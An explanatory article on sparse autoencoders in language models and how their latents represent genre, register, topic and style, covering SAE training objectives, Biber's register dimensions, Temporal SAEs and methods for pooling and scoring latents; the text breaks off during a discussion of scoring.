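# Genre and style features in sparse autoencoder decompositions of language models

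## Sparse autoencoders, and what genre, register, topic and style are

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal vectors of a larger one as short sums of directions from a large dictionary. Interpretability researchers use SAEs to study what goes on inside trained language models. Many units in these dictionaries respond to something concrete, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, an apostrophe or the number 5. Others respond to the kind of text the model is processing, such as a legal contract, a casual chat or a short story. Understanding these units requires some background in interpretability. It also requires some distinctions from linguistics, because the everyday word "style" covers several different things.

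### Tokens, the residual stream and superposition

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens. Common short words usually stay whole, rarer words are split into pieces, and punctuation marks often get their own tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running sum at a token position is called the residual stream. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, adds information about earlier tokens to the vectors of later ones. By the middle layers, a token's vector therefore holds much more than the token's identity.

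*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 numbers per token. Most of these numbers do not track a single property of the text. Even the one that best tracked apostrophes represented different things depending on how strongly it was active.

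The usual explanation is superposition. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so a model that gave every property its own perpendicular direction could track 512 properties and no more. A network can get round the limit with directions that are merely close to perpendicular, of which a high-dimensional space holds a great many. The price is interference, since a strong signal along one direction leaks a little into its neighbours. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the arrangement pays only when properties are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once; otherwise the interference cancels the gain. (Genre meets this condition in a slightly odd way. Most documents are not contracts, so the property is rare across a corpus, but inside a contract it holds at every token.)

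All this assumes that models represent properties as directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. It has held up well, with some known exceptions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists methods that model whole subspaces or curved surfaces because a single direction does not always suffice.

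### The autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. Write $x$ for the residual-stream vector at one token, with $D$ numbers in it, and give the dictionary $F$ units, where $F$ is several times $D$ or more. Many papers call the units "features". The name latent is safer, because it keeps the unit apart from the property that somebody thinks it represents. The encoder computes an activation for each latent $i$:

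$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, the dot product measures how far $x$ points along $w_i$, and ReLU replaces any negative result by zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active latents:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the thing that the latent adds to the reconstruction whenever it is active. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimises the average over many tokens of

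$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the sum is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the factor $\|d_i\|$ because otherwise training could halve every activation and double every decoder direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the output.

This formula rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, and nothing in it refers to meaning. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that recovering the structure the model uses is a separate achievement and must be tested separately. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries therefore missed up to 35% of the variance, some of which could concern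 style. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

Researchers enforce sparsity in three common ways.

The penalty above is called L1, after the mathematical name for a sum of absolute values. Penalising the number of active latents would be more natural, but gradient-based training can't use a plain count because small changes in activation almost never change it. L1 also causes shrinkage, meaning that the trained SAE understates the strength of latents that should be active, because the penalty grows with their activation.

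TopK drops the penalty. The SAE keeps the $K$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises only the reconstruction error. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, found that TopK cut the number of active latents from around 150 to 50 while reconstruction stayed as good or got better.

JumpReLU sets latent activations below a threshold $\theta$ to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

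None of the three is clearly best. The BatchTopK variant, which fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, reconstructs better than TopK, but Lamsiyah and colleagues describe its comparison with JumpReLU on one of Google's Gemma models as mixed. They also cite a synthetic test in which researchers generated data from 128 known directions and checked how many a TopK autoencoder would find. It recovered 98.4% of them with $K$ at 20 but only 23.4% with $K$ at 50. Nobody knows the right $K$ for a real language model in advance.

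### A toy example

This example uses an activation with three numbers and a dictionary of five latents, whose labels are invented. Three dimensions cannot hold five mutually perpendicular directions, so some must overlap. To keep the arithmetic short, each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction and all biases are zero. Cunningham and colleagues also used such "tied" weights in the autoencoders they trained.

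| Latent | Label | Decoder direction | Activation at token A, $x = (-1.2, -1.6, 1)$ | Activation at token B, $x = (2, 1.5, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a person's name | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | a question | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | casual wording | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | lateness | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | legal wording | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | 0.16 | 0 |

Token A is exactly twice the lateness direction plus the casual direction. The encoder activates the latents for both at the right strengths, but it also weakly activates the latent for legal wording. This weak activation is interference from lateness, which occurs because latents 4 and 5 overlap.

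An L1 autoencoder can remove the trace by learning a bias of −0.2 on every latent. The activations become 0.8 for casual wording, 1.8 for lateness and 0 for legal wording. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.4. The correct activations, 1 and 2, have no reconstruction error, so their total loss is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The understated activations have a reconstruction error of 0.08, so their total loss is 0.08 + 0.4 × 2.6 = 1.12. Training therefore favors the understated activations, which is an example of shrinkage.

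TopK with $K$ = 2 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 both give the right result at token A. At token B, where three latents should be active, JumpReLU keeps all three, but TopK drops the one for casual wording. The casual signal is as strong as it was at token A, but the signals for a name and a question are stronger. He and colleagues mention this weakness as a reason to replace TopK with a threshold after training. This seems to be a particular problem for studying register, because TopK can drop a weak, steady signal about the kind of text at any token where signals about the current word are stronger.

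### Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

Training hundreds of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so many studies of genre and style use SAEs from two public suites. One is Gemma Scope, which Lieberum and colleagues released in 2024. It covers every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its SAEs use JumpReLU, and He and colleagues report dictionary sizes of 16K, 64K and 128K latents, with some between 256K and 1 million for parts of the models.

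Llama Scope is He and colleagues' suite of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. It has 256 SAEs, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites within a layer and two sizes. The sizes are 32K and 128K latents, which are eight and thirty-two times the length of the residual vector. A quarter of the SAEs read the residual stream. The rest read the output of a layer's attention or feed-forward part, or approximate what the feed-forward part computes. He and colleagues trained them on a mixture of web pages, code, books, scientific papers and question-and-answer threads, and cut every document off at 1,024 tokens. Kinds of text that are rare in such a mixture are less likely to get latents of their own.

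### Topic, genre, register and style

GPT-4, working from examples, labelled one of the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries "legal terms and court case references". The label predicted the latent's activations on other text only weakly, with a correlation of 0.19. Even a higher correlation would not have shown whether the latent tracks law as a subject, the court judgment as a form of document, or the way lawyers write, which linguists distinguish with separate terms.

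Topic is what a text is about. The standard account of the other three terms comes from the linguists Biber and Conrad, who treat them in *Register, Genre, and Style* as three ways of looking at a text. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as conversation or academic prose. Its marks occur throughout a text and serve a function in that situation. Conversation, for example, is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are talking to each other. Genre concerns the conventions that build a complete text, such as the opening and close of a letter, and a mark of genre may occur only once. The marks of a style also occur throughout a text, but they reflect the taste of an author or a period rather than the demands of the situation. *Neurobiber* (2025), which presents a tool for measuring such marks, relates style to register by saying that authors adopt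 the patterns of a register or diverge from them.

Here is a text message to a friend: "Hey, I'm running late, the train's stuck outside Leeds. Start dinner without me?" Each version below changes one of the four properties and keeps the other three roughly the same.

| What changes | The message |
|---|---|
| Topic | Hey, I'm locked out, the key's stuck inside the door. Lend me your spare? |
| Genre (now a haiku) | Train's stuck outside Leeds. / Hey, start dinner without me? / I'm running so late. |
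| Register (now to an employer who is the host) | I apologise, but I will arrive late, as my train has stopped outside Leeds. Please begin dinner without me. |
| Style (another friend's habits) | Running late!!! Train = stuck, outside Leeds. Dinner: start without me??? |

The haiku keeps nearly every word of the original, and only the syllable count and line breaks make it a haiku. A latent that responded only to vocabulary would miss the change. The exclamation marks in the last row could be one person's habit, or they could be how everybody in a certain group chat writes, which Biber and Conrad would call register. The text would be the same in either case, so the activations would be too.

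Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, complains that much of the computer science literature uses "register", "genre" and "text type" interchangeably and takes its categories from whatever labels a corpus came with. There is also no fixed list of registers. Biber and Conrad count academic prose as a register, but also medical research articles and the methods sections of those articles. The right level of specificity depends on the question. Feature splitting in SAEs is similar, in that one latent in a small dictionary divides into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

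### Biber's dimensions

Very few registers have a word or construction that appears in no other register. News reports and conversations both contain nouns and pronouns, but conversations have more pronouns and fewer nouns. A single marker can mislead, as the messages above show. First-person pronouns are typical of casual talk, yet the formal message has four in 19 words and the casual one has two in 13.

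Linguist Douglas Biber developed multidimensional analysis to find sets of linguistic features that occur together in texts. His retrospective on the method, *Multi-Dimensional analysis* (Biber, 2014), traces the idea to earlier scholars who warned against studying markers in isolation and urged attention to such sets. Some of them had compiled sets by intuition. Biber wanted to find them by counting, so he wrote a program that tagged grammatical features in large collections of text. It tagged 41 features for his 1984 dissertation and 67 for the 1988 book that made the method known.

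The counts go into a table with a row for each text and a column for each feature. Factor analysis then extracts a few axes that account for most of the correlation between the columns. A feature's loading on an axis is close to 1 if its frequency rises in step with the axis, and close to −1 if it falls. On Biber's first axis, "private" verbs such as "believe" load at 0.96, according to the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a list in which contractions load at 0.90 and nouns at −0.80. A person names the axis only after seeing which features have clustered on it. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature frequencies.

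| Dimension | Its two ends | Features that mark the first-named end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | involved / informational | private verbs, contractions, present tense, "you" |
| 2 | narrative / non-narrative | past tense, third-person pronouns |
| 3 | explicit / situation-dependent reference | relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalisations |
| 4 | overt persuasion / neutral exposition | infinitives, "will" and "would", verbs of urging |
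| 5 | abstract / non-abstract information | passives, linking words such as "however" |
| 6 | elaboration on the fly / integrated information | "that" clauses after verbs, demonstratives |

The names for the ends of each dimension follow Milička, Marklová and Cvrček's *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025). That paper lists the ends of the third dimension in the opposite order from the one used here, which does not fit the loadings. Some accounts, including Bamberg's, count a seventh dimension. In Nieth and colleagues' list, that dimension is based only on "seem" and "appear".

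These clusters are evidence about register, not just a summary of counts, because the features in them have little else in common. No rule of grammar ties contractions to verbs of thinking or to the word "you". They become more frequent together because people who talk in real time to someone in front of them need all three. Biber reports that an opposition between "oral" and "literate" language is the first dimension in nearly every study of this kind, in languages as different as Somali and Korean, and even in collections that contain only writing. A narrative dimension also appears in nearly all of these studies, and Biber considers both candidates for universals. More specialised dimensions depend on the features counted and the texts in the corpus, and some are found in only one language. In Somali, for example, a dimension of distanced but directive interaction sets personal letters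 apart from everything else.

Register is hard for an SAE to capture. Nieth and colleagues note that the grammatical counts become stable only in texts of about 400 tokens, whereas an SAE receives the vector of one token at a time. A latent tied to a single construction detects only one of the 67 markers on Biber's list. Even contractions, which are one marker, are split across more than one latent: Cunningham and colleagues describe one that fires on the apostrophe in words like "I'll" and another that fires on the apostrophe in words like "don't".

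Sparsity can split a register further. At token A, lateness and casual wording together add 3 units of L1 penalty. If lateness came up mostly in casual messages, training could add a latent in the direction of $x$. This latent would reconstruct $x$ just as well with an activation of $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24, which would lower the penalty. The dictionary would then contain a latent for lateness in casual text, and the general casual latent would be inactive at that token. In a closely related effect called absorption, a specialised latent carries the broader property, and the general latent stays off where its label suggests it should be on. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive latent does not prove the information is absent.

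A better outcome is mathematically possible. A Biber dimension is a weighted sum, so it is a direction in a space with 67 axes, just as a decoder direction is a direction in the residual stream. Since attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, a model could in principle gather the scattered markers and keep the running result along a single direction, where one latent might pick it up. Early evidence on slang falls between the two outcomes. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) compared the hundred latents most associated with informal register in each of three languages and found the signal spread over many of them, with 9 latents common to all three lists at one layer and 10 at a deeper one.

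## How latents that fire on single tokens can represent a whole passage

When a language model processes a tenancy agreement, the SAE encodes the vector for "the" without access to the words around it. A latent can fire on "the" in a contract but not in a short story only because attention has already added context to the vector.

### How context reaches a single token

Attention adds a weighted average of information from earlier positions. As a simplified example, suppose that part of a layer gives equal weight to the last 50 tokens, and that each contraction among them contributes one unit along a "casual" direction. If four of the 50 are contractions, the current vector gains 4/50 = 0.08 units along that direction, whether the current token is "don't" or "Tuesday". The model then has a running frequency of contractions at every position, much like the counts Biber's program made for whole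 texts. Real attention weights are uneven and depend on the tokens, so the example shows only that a transformer could do this.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how much a token's vector has in common with its context by trying to rebuild it as a weighted sum of the vectors before it. In the two language models they tested, a sum over 500 earlier tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. Chance explains part of this, because residual vectors in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions and any 500 independent directions would capture about 22% of a random vector. Some of the remainder may be common to all texts, so the 80% does not measure how much information a vector holds about genre.

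At each token, attention in these models covers only that token and the ones before it. The opening words of a contract give little evidence of the kind of document, so a latent for contracts can't respond reliably until more evidence has built up. Consistent with this, Lubana and colleagues estimated how many independent directions the model's activation vectors vary along and found that the number rose steadily with position in the text. Judging a whole document therefore requires pooling, which combines a latent's activations over all tokens into one number.

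### Passage-level, token-in-context and dense latents

A latent can carry information about a passage in three ways. The table gives invented activations for a sentence from a tenancy agreement.

| Latent | The | tenant | shall | pay | the | rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract text (passage-level) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| "The" in contracts (token-in-context) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
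| Nearness to the start of a sentence (dense) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

A passage-level latent stays active over most tokens of a passage. A token-in-context latent fires on one word or class of words, but only in a certain kind of text. A dense latent is active on a large share of all tokens in the corpus, often defined as more than 10%. Whether a passage-level latent is also dense depends on how common its kind of text is. A latent could fire on every token of every contract and still be active on far less than 10% of the corpus, because contracts are rare, but one that did the same for informational prose would probably be dense.

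*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes early examples from a one-layer transformer. Its SAEs read the layer's 512 feed-forward neurons rather than the residual stream. One latent fired on the long strings of A, T, C and G that represent DNA, and ten random examples with high activations were all DNA sequences. The token "CAT" can occur in such a string or in an ordinary sentence in capitals, so a latent that picks out DNA reliably must draw on neighbouring tokens.

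Another latent in the same dictionary fired on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. In a random sample of text, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", and a different Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places. Measuring how much of a text was Arabic with the general latent would therefore have produced an undercount. The prefix latent resembles a token-in-context latent, but the letters of the prefix are enough to identify the script, whereas a latent for "the" in mathematical prose would have to rely on context because "the" looks the same in all English text.

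### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries have more room for token-in-context latents. With 1,000 common tokens and 50 kinds of text, a dictionary could have one latent for each token and one for each kind, which makes 1,050 latents with two active at every token. It could instead have one latent for each combination, which makes 50,000 latents with one active at every token. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations, as it did for lateness in casual messages. All 50,000 would fit in a dictionary of 128,000 latents but not in one of 16,000.

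This can produce feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues observed in their dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. In the example, the latent for "the" would split into 50 latents, one for each kind of text, and the latent for contracts would split into 1,000, one for each token. A latent specific to the genre would still fire at every token, but no single latent would represent the genre across all tokens.

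Public dictionaries contain many latents for the same word. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) searched the automated labels for one layer of a public SAE and listed more than fifty latents that they say fire specifically on "the". The list doesn't show the contexts in which these latents fire, so some may differ by grammatical position rather than by kind of text.

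A general latent can also exist alongside narrower ones. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined latents near the end of Gemma-2-2B that make the next token more likely to start with certain letters. One promotes tokens that begin with "c" and is active on 14% of all tokens, while another promotes tokens that begin with "cu" and is active on 0.6%. They attribute the difference in breadth to feature splitting.

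Splitting may also affect properties that vary by degree. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations near some point vary in at least as many independent ways as the number of latents the SAE can activate per token, an SAE with low error must use different sets of latents for nearby points. Formality varies gradually from a text message to a statute. If it is one of the ways activations vary in such a region, an SAE could use separate latents for different ranges of formality, and a researcher might mistake these for unrelated findings.

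### Dense latents and shifts within a text

Dense latents are hard to interpret from the tokens they fire on, and some researchers have added penalties to SAE training to get rid of them. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are by-products of training. They removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. So at least in this layer, the dense signal comes from the residual stream.

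Most latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent both ends of one axis. Biber's dimensions also have two ends, such as involved and informational, so a register axis in the residual stream might well appear as such a pair. Sun and colleagues did not identify a register axis, but their six classes of dense latent, which include position and parts of speech, cover less than half of the dense latents they found.

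Some of the position latents, mostly in early layers, track the distance from the start of a paragraph. Line breaks that the researchers inserted only for formatting did not affect these latents, which suggests they follow real paragraph boundaries rather than the newline character.

In the middle layers, some pairs of opposite latents track changes of subject. One latent stays active over a long run of tokens, and the opposite latent often takes over when the main topic or entity changes. The meaning of each latent seems to depend on the document. A pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents, because each seems to attach to whatever idea is prominent in the current text.

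They tested this by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the residual stream while the model writes. The test had four steps:

1. Gemma-2-2B processed a web text of at least 400 tokens, and the researchers collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair had fired.
2. The model continued the text without steering, and another language model judged which latent's phrases the continuation resembled.
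3. The model continued the text again with steering towards one latent, and then towards the other.
4. The researchers counted the cases where steering changed the verdict, and how often the change was in the intended direction.

The changes were in the intended direction 81.5% of the time for one pair at layer 13 and 76.5% of the time for one at layer 12. The specific phrases mattered a lot. Across the eleven pairs with the best scores, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the phrases came from the same text, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These are the clearest cases, and Sun and colleagues accept that the latents might still represent some abstract general property that nobody has managed to name.

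Researchers could easily mistake a context-binding latent for a genre latent. When a language model labelled one of the layer 12 latents from five examples in a single document, it wrote that the latent fires on mentions of genres, particularly science fiction, fantasy and horror. Examples from other documents led to labels about a rock band and about childhood trauma, and examples mixed from several documents led to vague labels such as "lists or enumerations". Long activation in one text is therefore weak evidence that a latent represents genre. A genre latent should also respond to the same genre in many unrelated documents.

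### Why ordinary training overlooks slow signals

The SAE loss is an average over tokens, so shuffling all the tokens in the training data leaves it unchanged. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to a statistical assumption that the latents active at one position are independent of those at the next. Genre is a counterexample, since a token in the middle of a contract almost always has another contract token after it. Ordinary SAEs can still learn passage-level latents, because each token's vector contains information about its context, but the loss doesn't reward them for keeping a latent steady from one token to the next.

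Lubana and colleagues split the activations over a text into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part with equal energy. They then compared each part with the latents of three ordinary SAEs, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part, so ordinary SAEs capture slow information but match the fast part more closely.

### Temporal SAEs

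Bhalla and colleagues changed the training objective to encourage latents that stay steady across nearby tokens. They start from a simple model of how people produce language, in which a writer's choice of each token depends on high-level variables, such as meaning and intent, and low-level variables, such as a word's grammatical gender. They assume that the high-level variables stay nearly constant over nearby tokens and are enough on their own to approximately reconstruct the language model's vector, with the low-level variables supplying the rest.

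The dictionary follows this division. A fifth of the latents are high-level and the other four fifths are low-level. Number the latents so that the first $h$ are high-level. With the same symbols as before, there are two reconstruction losses:

$$L_{high} = \Big\|x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i=1}^{h} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2 \qquad L_{all} = \Big\|x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2$$

$L_{high}$ trains the high-level latents to rebuild the vector as well as they can by themselves, and $L_{all}$ lets the low-level latents fill in what is missing. This nested arrangement comes from the earlier Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls.

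Temporal SAEs add a contrastive loss. Each training batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens from different places in the corpus. Write $z_t^{(n)}$ for the list of high-level activations at the later token of pair $n$, $z_{t-1}^{(n)}$ for the list at the earlier token, and $s$ for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no active latents in common. The main part of the loss is

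$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(n)}, z_{t-1}^{(n)}\big)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(n)}, z_{t-1}^{(m)}\big)}$$

A second term does the same with the earlier and later tokens swapped. The loss is low when a token's high-level latents resemble those of its neighbour and differ from those of tokens in other pairs. Without the comparison with other pairs, the SAE could use the same high-level activations everywhere, which would be perfectly steady but uninformative. With two pairs in the batch, that solution gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If each passage activates one latent of its own, the loss falls to 0.31.

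The contrastive loss may favour topic over register. Suppose two passages are casual but have different topics, and each activates one latent for its topic. Adding a shared latent for casual text, as active as the topic latents, raises the similarity between the passages from 0 to 0.5 and the loss from 0.31 to 0.47. Training can lower the loss by moving the casual signal into the low-level part, where the contrastive loss doesn't apply. When two passages share a topic but differ in register, the shared topic latent raises the loss instead. But there are fewer registers than topics, so two random passages are more likely to share a register. The reconstruction losses could outweigh this effect.

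### What Temporal SAEs recover

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160m and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 latents and an average of 20 active per token. They compared these SAEs with Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs of the same size and with the models' raw activations. The Matryoshka SAE is the most informative comparison because it divides the dictionary in the same way but has no contrastive loss.

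The main test used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The researchers trained probes to predict a token's part of speech, which individual question it came from, and that question's category, such as European history or professional medicine. Some probes used only the 1, 5, 10 or 20 latents whose mean activation differed most between positive and negative examples, while others used all latents or the full raw vector.

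Temporal SAEs clearly beat both other kinds of SAE on question category and question identity, with little or no loss on part of speech. The same was true on Wikipedia and on a corpus of web pages sorted by domain. Bhalla and colleagues present these accuracies as charts, but they give exact figures for the effects of changes to the method. This table shows how those changes affected probe scores with five latents on Pythia-160m.

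| Change to the Temporal SAE | Question category | Question identity | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity loss, with no comparison to other pairs | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Random recent token in place of the adjacent one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Half of the latents high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| A tenth of the latents high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The first row supports the contrastive design, since only training neighbouring tokens to have similar latents recovers less about the passage. The second row shows that comparing tokens that are further apart makes it easier to distinguish passages but harder to recover grammar. That loss might be acceptable when looking for genre but not register, because many of Biber's markers are grammatical.

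The Temporal SAE's high-level latents also vary more smoothly from token to token. A latent's score is its largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to how much the model's own vector changed, so lower scores mean smoother latents. In Gemma-2-2B, the high-level latents scored 0.10 and the low-level ones 0.15, while the corresponding parts of the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.15 and 0.12. But over the whole dictionary, the Temporal SAE scored 0.13, the same as BatchTopK. The contrastive loss seems to have separated the smoother latents from the rest without making the dictionary smoother overall.

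This sorting is incomplete, because information about parts of speech is spread equally over the two parts, according to the appendix. Neither Temporal SAEs nor the Matryoshka SAE has a clear advantage in feature splitting, although the paper claims that Temporal SAEs suffer less from it. The paper reports an average of 2.19 split latents for Temporal SAEs and 1.96 for the Matryoshka SAE, with wide variation. Temporal SAEs lose little reconstruction accuracy. On Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal and Matryoshka SAEs both explained 75% of the variance, and BatchTopK explained 76%.

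None of the probes isolates register or style. Question category measures topic, and the questions all come from exams, so genre is constant and register varies little. A probe for question identity could use anything that sets one question apart, including its wording, but names and technical terms would often be enough. A test of register would need passages on the same topic written in different registers.

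Some of the automated labels describe more than topic. Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, an 1832 letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The most active latents changed clearly at the joins, and their labels included "formal language" as well as "math concepts". Some latents kept firing after the passage that had activated them ended. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model retains earlier context, so even a true passage-level latent may describe the previous passage for a while.

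A label about register can also mislead. The researchers compared responses that human raters had chosen or rejected for safety, and found that a latent labelled "legal and formal language" was more active on the rejected ones. They attribute this largely to length. Rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38, and the longer responses more often contained quotations and formal wording.

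### Separating the predictable part of a vector

Lubana and colleagues instead split each activation vector into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new, a method they call Temporal Feature Analysis. An attention layer computes the predictable part from the preceding vectors, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes the rest. The combined method reconstructed the activations of Gemma-2-2B about as well as ordinary SAEs did. The predictable part scored 0.75 for similarity to the slowly changing half of the activations, twice the score of any ordinary SAE.

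Its closest test of register used 1,000 conversations between users and an AI assistant. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, only the predictable part cleanly separated the users' tokens from the assistant's, while ordinary SAEs gave diffuse clouds. Users and assistants write differently, but they also play different roles in the conversation, so the separation could reflect either or both of these differences.

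The predictable part is steadier but harder to read, because it has no limit on how many units are active and so doesn't give the short list of latents that makes an SAE useful. The method also worked best around the middle of the models. At a layer about 81% of the way through a Llama model, the new part eventually accounted for most of the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context they no longer need for predicting the next token, and that ordinary SAEs may suit those layers better.

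The new part contains readable latents, including one for slang that Lubana and colleagues show. It fires on relevant cue phrases, much as a slang latent in Gemma Scope does. A latent like this detects casual wording where it occurs, which is different from tracking the register between slang words.

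## Finding the latents that respond to a genre or style

The usual search for a genre or style latent starts with two sets of texts, one with the property and one without it. A researcher runs both sets through the language model and its SAE and pools each latent's activations into one number per text. The researcher then scores and ranks the latents by how well that number separates the two sets. *A Universal Vibe?* took its hundred latents per language from the top of such a ranking. Both the pooling and the scoring can cause the wrong latents to rank highest.

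### Pooling

A latent's score for a text can be its maximum activation, its mean activation over all tokens, or the share of tokens on which it is active (its frequency). This table shows invented figures for three latents on a 100-token text.

| Latent | Tokens on which it is active | Activation on those tokens | Maximum | Mean | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual passage | 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
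| Contractions | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| One slang word | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The maximum does not reflect how much of the text a latent covers, so a text with eight contractions can have the same maximum as one with a single slang word. The mean does not distinguish a steady weak signal from a few strong ones. Frequency does not measure strength, so a weak activation counts as much as a strong one. Many studies also binarise the pooled number, recording only whether the latent fired anywhere in the text.

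Older work on pooling supports both the maximum and the average. *From BoW to CNN* (2018), a survey of methods for recognising textures in images, cites a theoretical analysis which found that maximum pooling suits sparse features. For classifying sentences with convolutional networks, *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) reports that maximum pooling consistently beat the alternatives, and that average pooling did much worse on the two datasets where the researchers tried it. But *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) found average pooling useful for classifying documents by topic. A single phrase can determine the class of a sentence, whereas evidence of a topic is spread throughout a document. Register is more like topic in this respect, which is a reason not to rely on the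 maximum alone.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compared several ways of feeding latents to a classifier. Summing each latent over all tokens and binarising the sum beat both a probe on the model's own activations and a simple word count. If the cut-off is zero, a binarised sum is the same as a binarised maximum, since latent activations are never negative. Keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest latents at each token, without binarising, sometimes did better than this method.

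### The length problem

A long text gives a latent more chances to fire. If a latent fires at random on a share $p$ of tokens, the probability that it fires at least once in a text of $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, the probability is about 9.5% for a text of 100 tokens and 63% for one of 1,000. Suppose the formal texts are reports of 1,000 tokens and the informal ones are messages of 100. The share of texts in which a latent fires would then be about 54 percentage points higher for the formal texts, even if the latent is unrelated to register, and a researcher who pools by the maximum would take it for a strong formality latent. Real latents tend to fire in runs, which makes the effect smaller, but the effect applies to thousands of latents at once.

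The simplest remedy is to cut all texts to the same number of tokens. This works better for register than for genre, because the cut may remove the close of a letter or the last couplet of a sonnet. Mean activation and frequency have no built-in bias towards long texts, but they are noisy in short ones. In a text of 100 tokens, frequency can only be 0, 1%, 2% and so on, so a latent with a true rate of 0.1% will nearly always show 0 and occasionally show ten times its true rate.

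### Scoring a latent

Suppose a latent is active in 300 of 1,000 informal texts and 60 of 1,000 formal ones. The difference in activation frequency, here the share of texts in which the latent is active, is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24. As a detector of informal text, the latent has a precision (the share of texts activating it that are informal) of 300/360 = 0.83 and a recall (the share of informal texts that activate it) of 0.30. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

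The standardised mean difference, or Cohen's $d$, also works on activations that have not been binarised. With $m$ for the mean of the pooled activations in a set and $s$ for their standard deviation,

$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}}$$

Dividing by the spread puts latents with large and small activations on the same scale. The table compares the latent above with a much more common one, with $d$ calculated from binarised activations.

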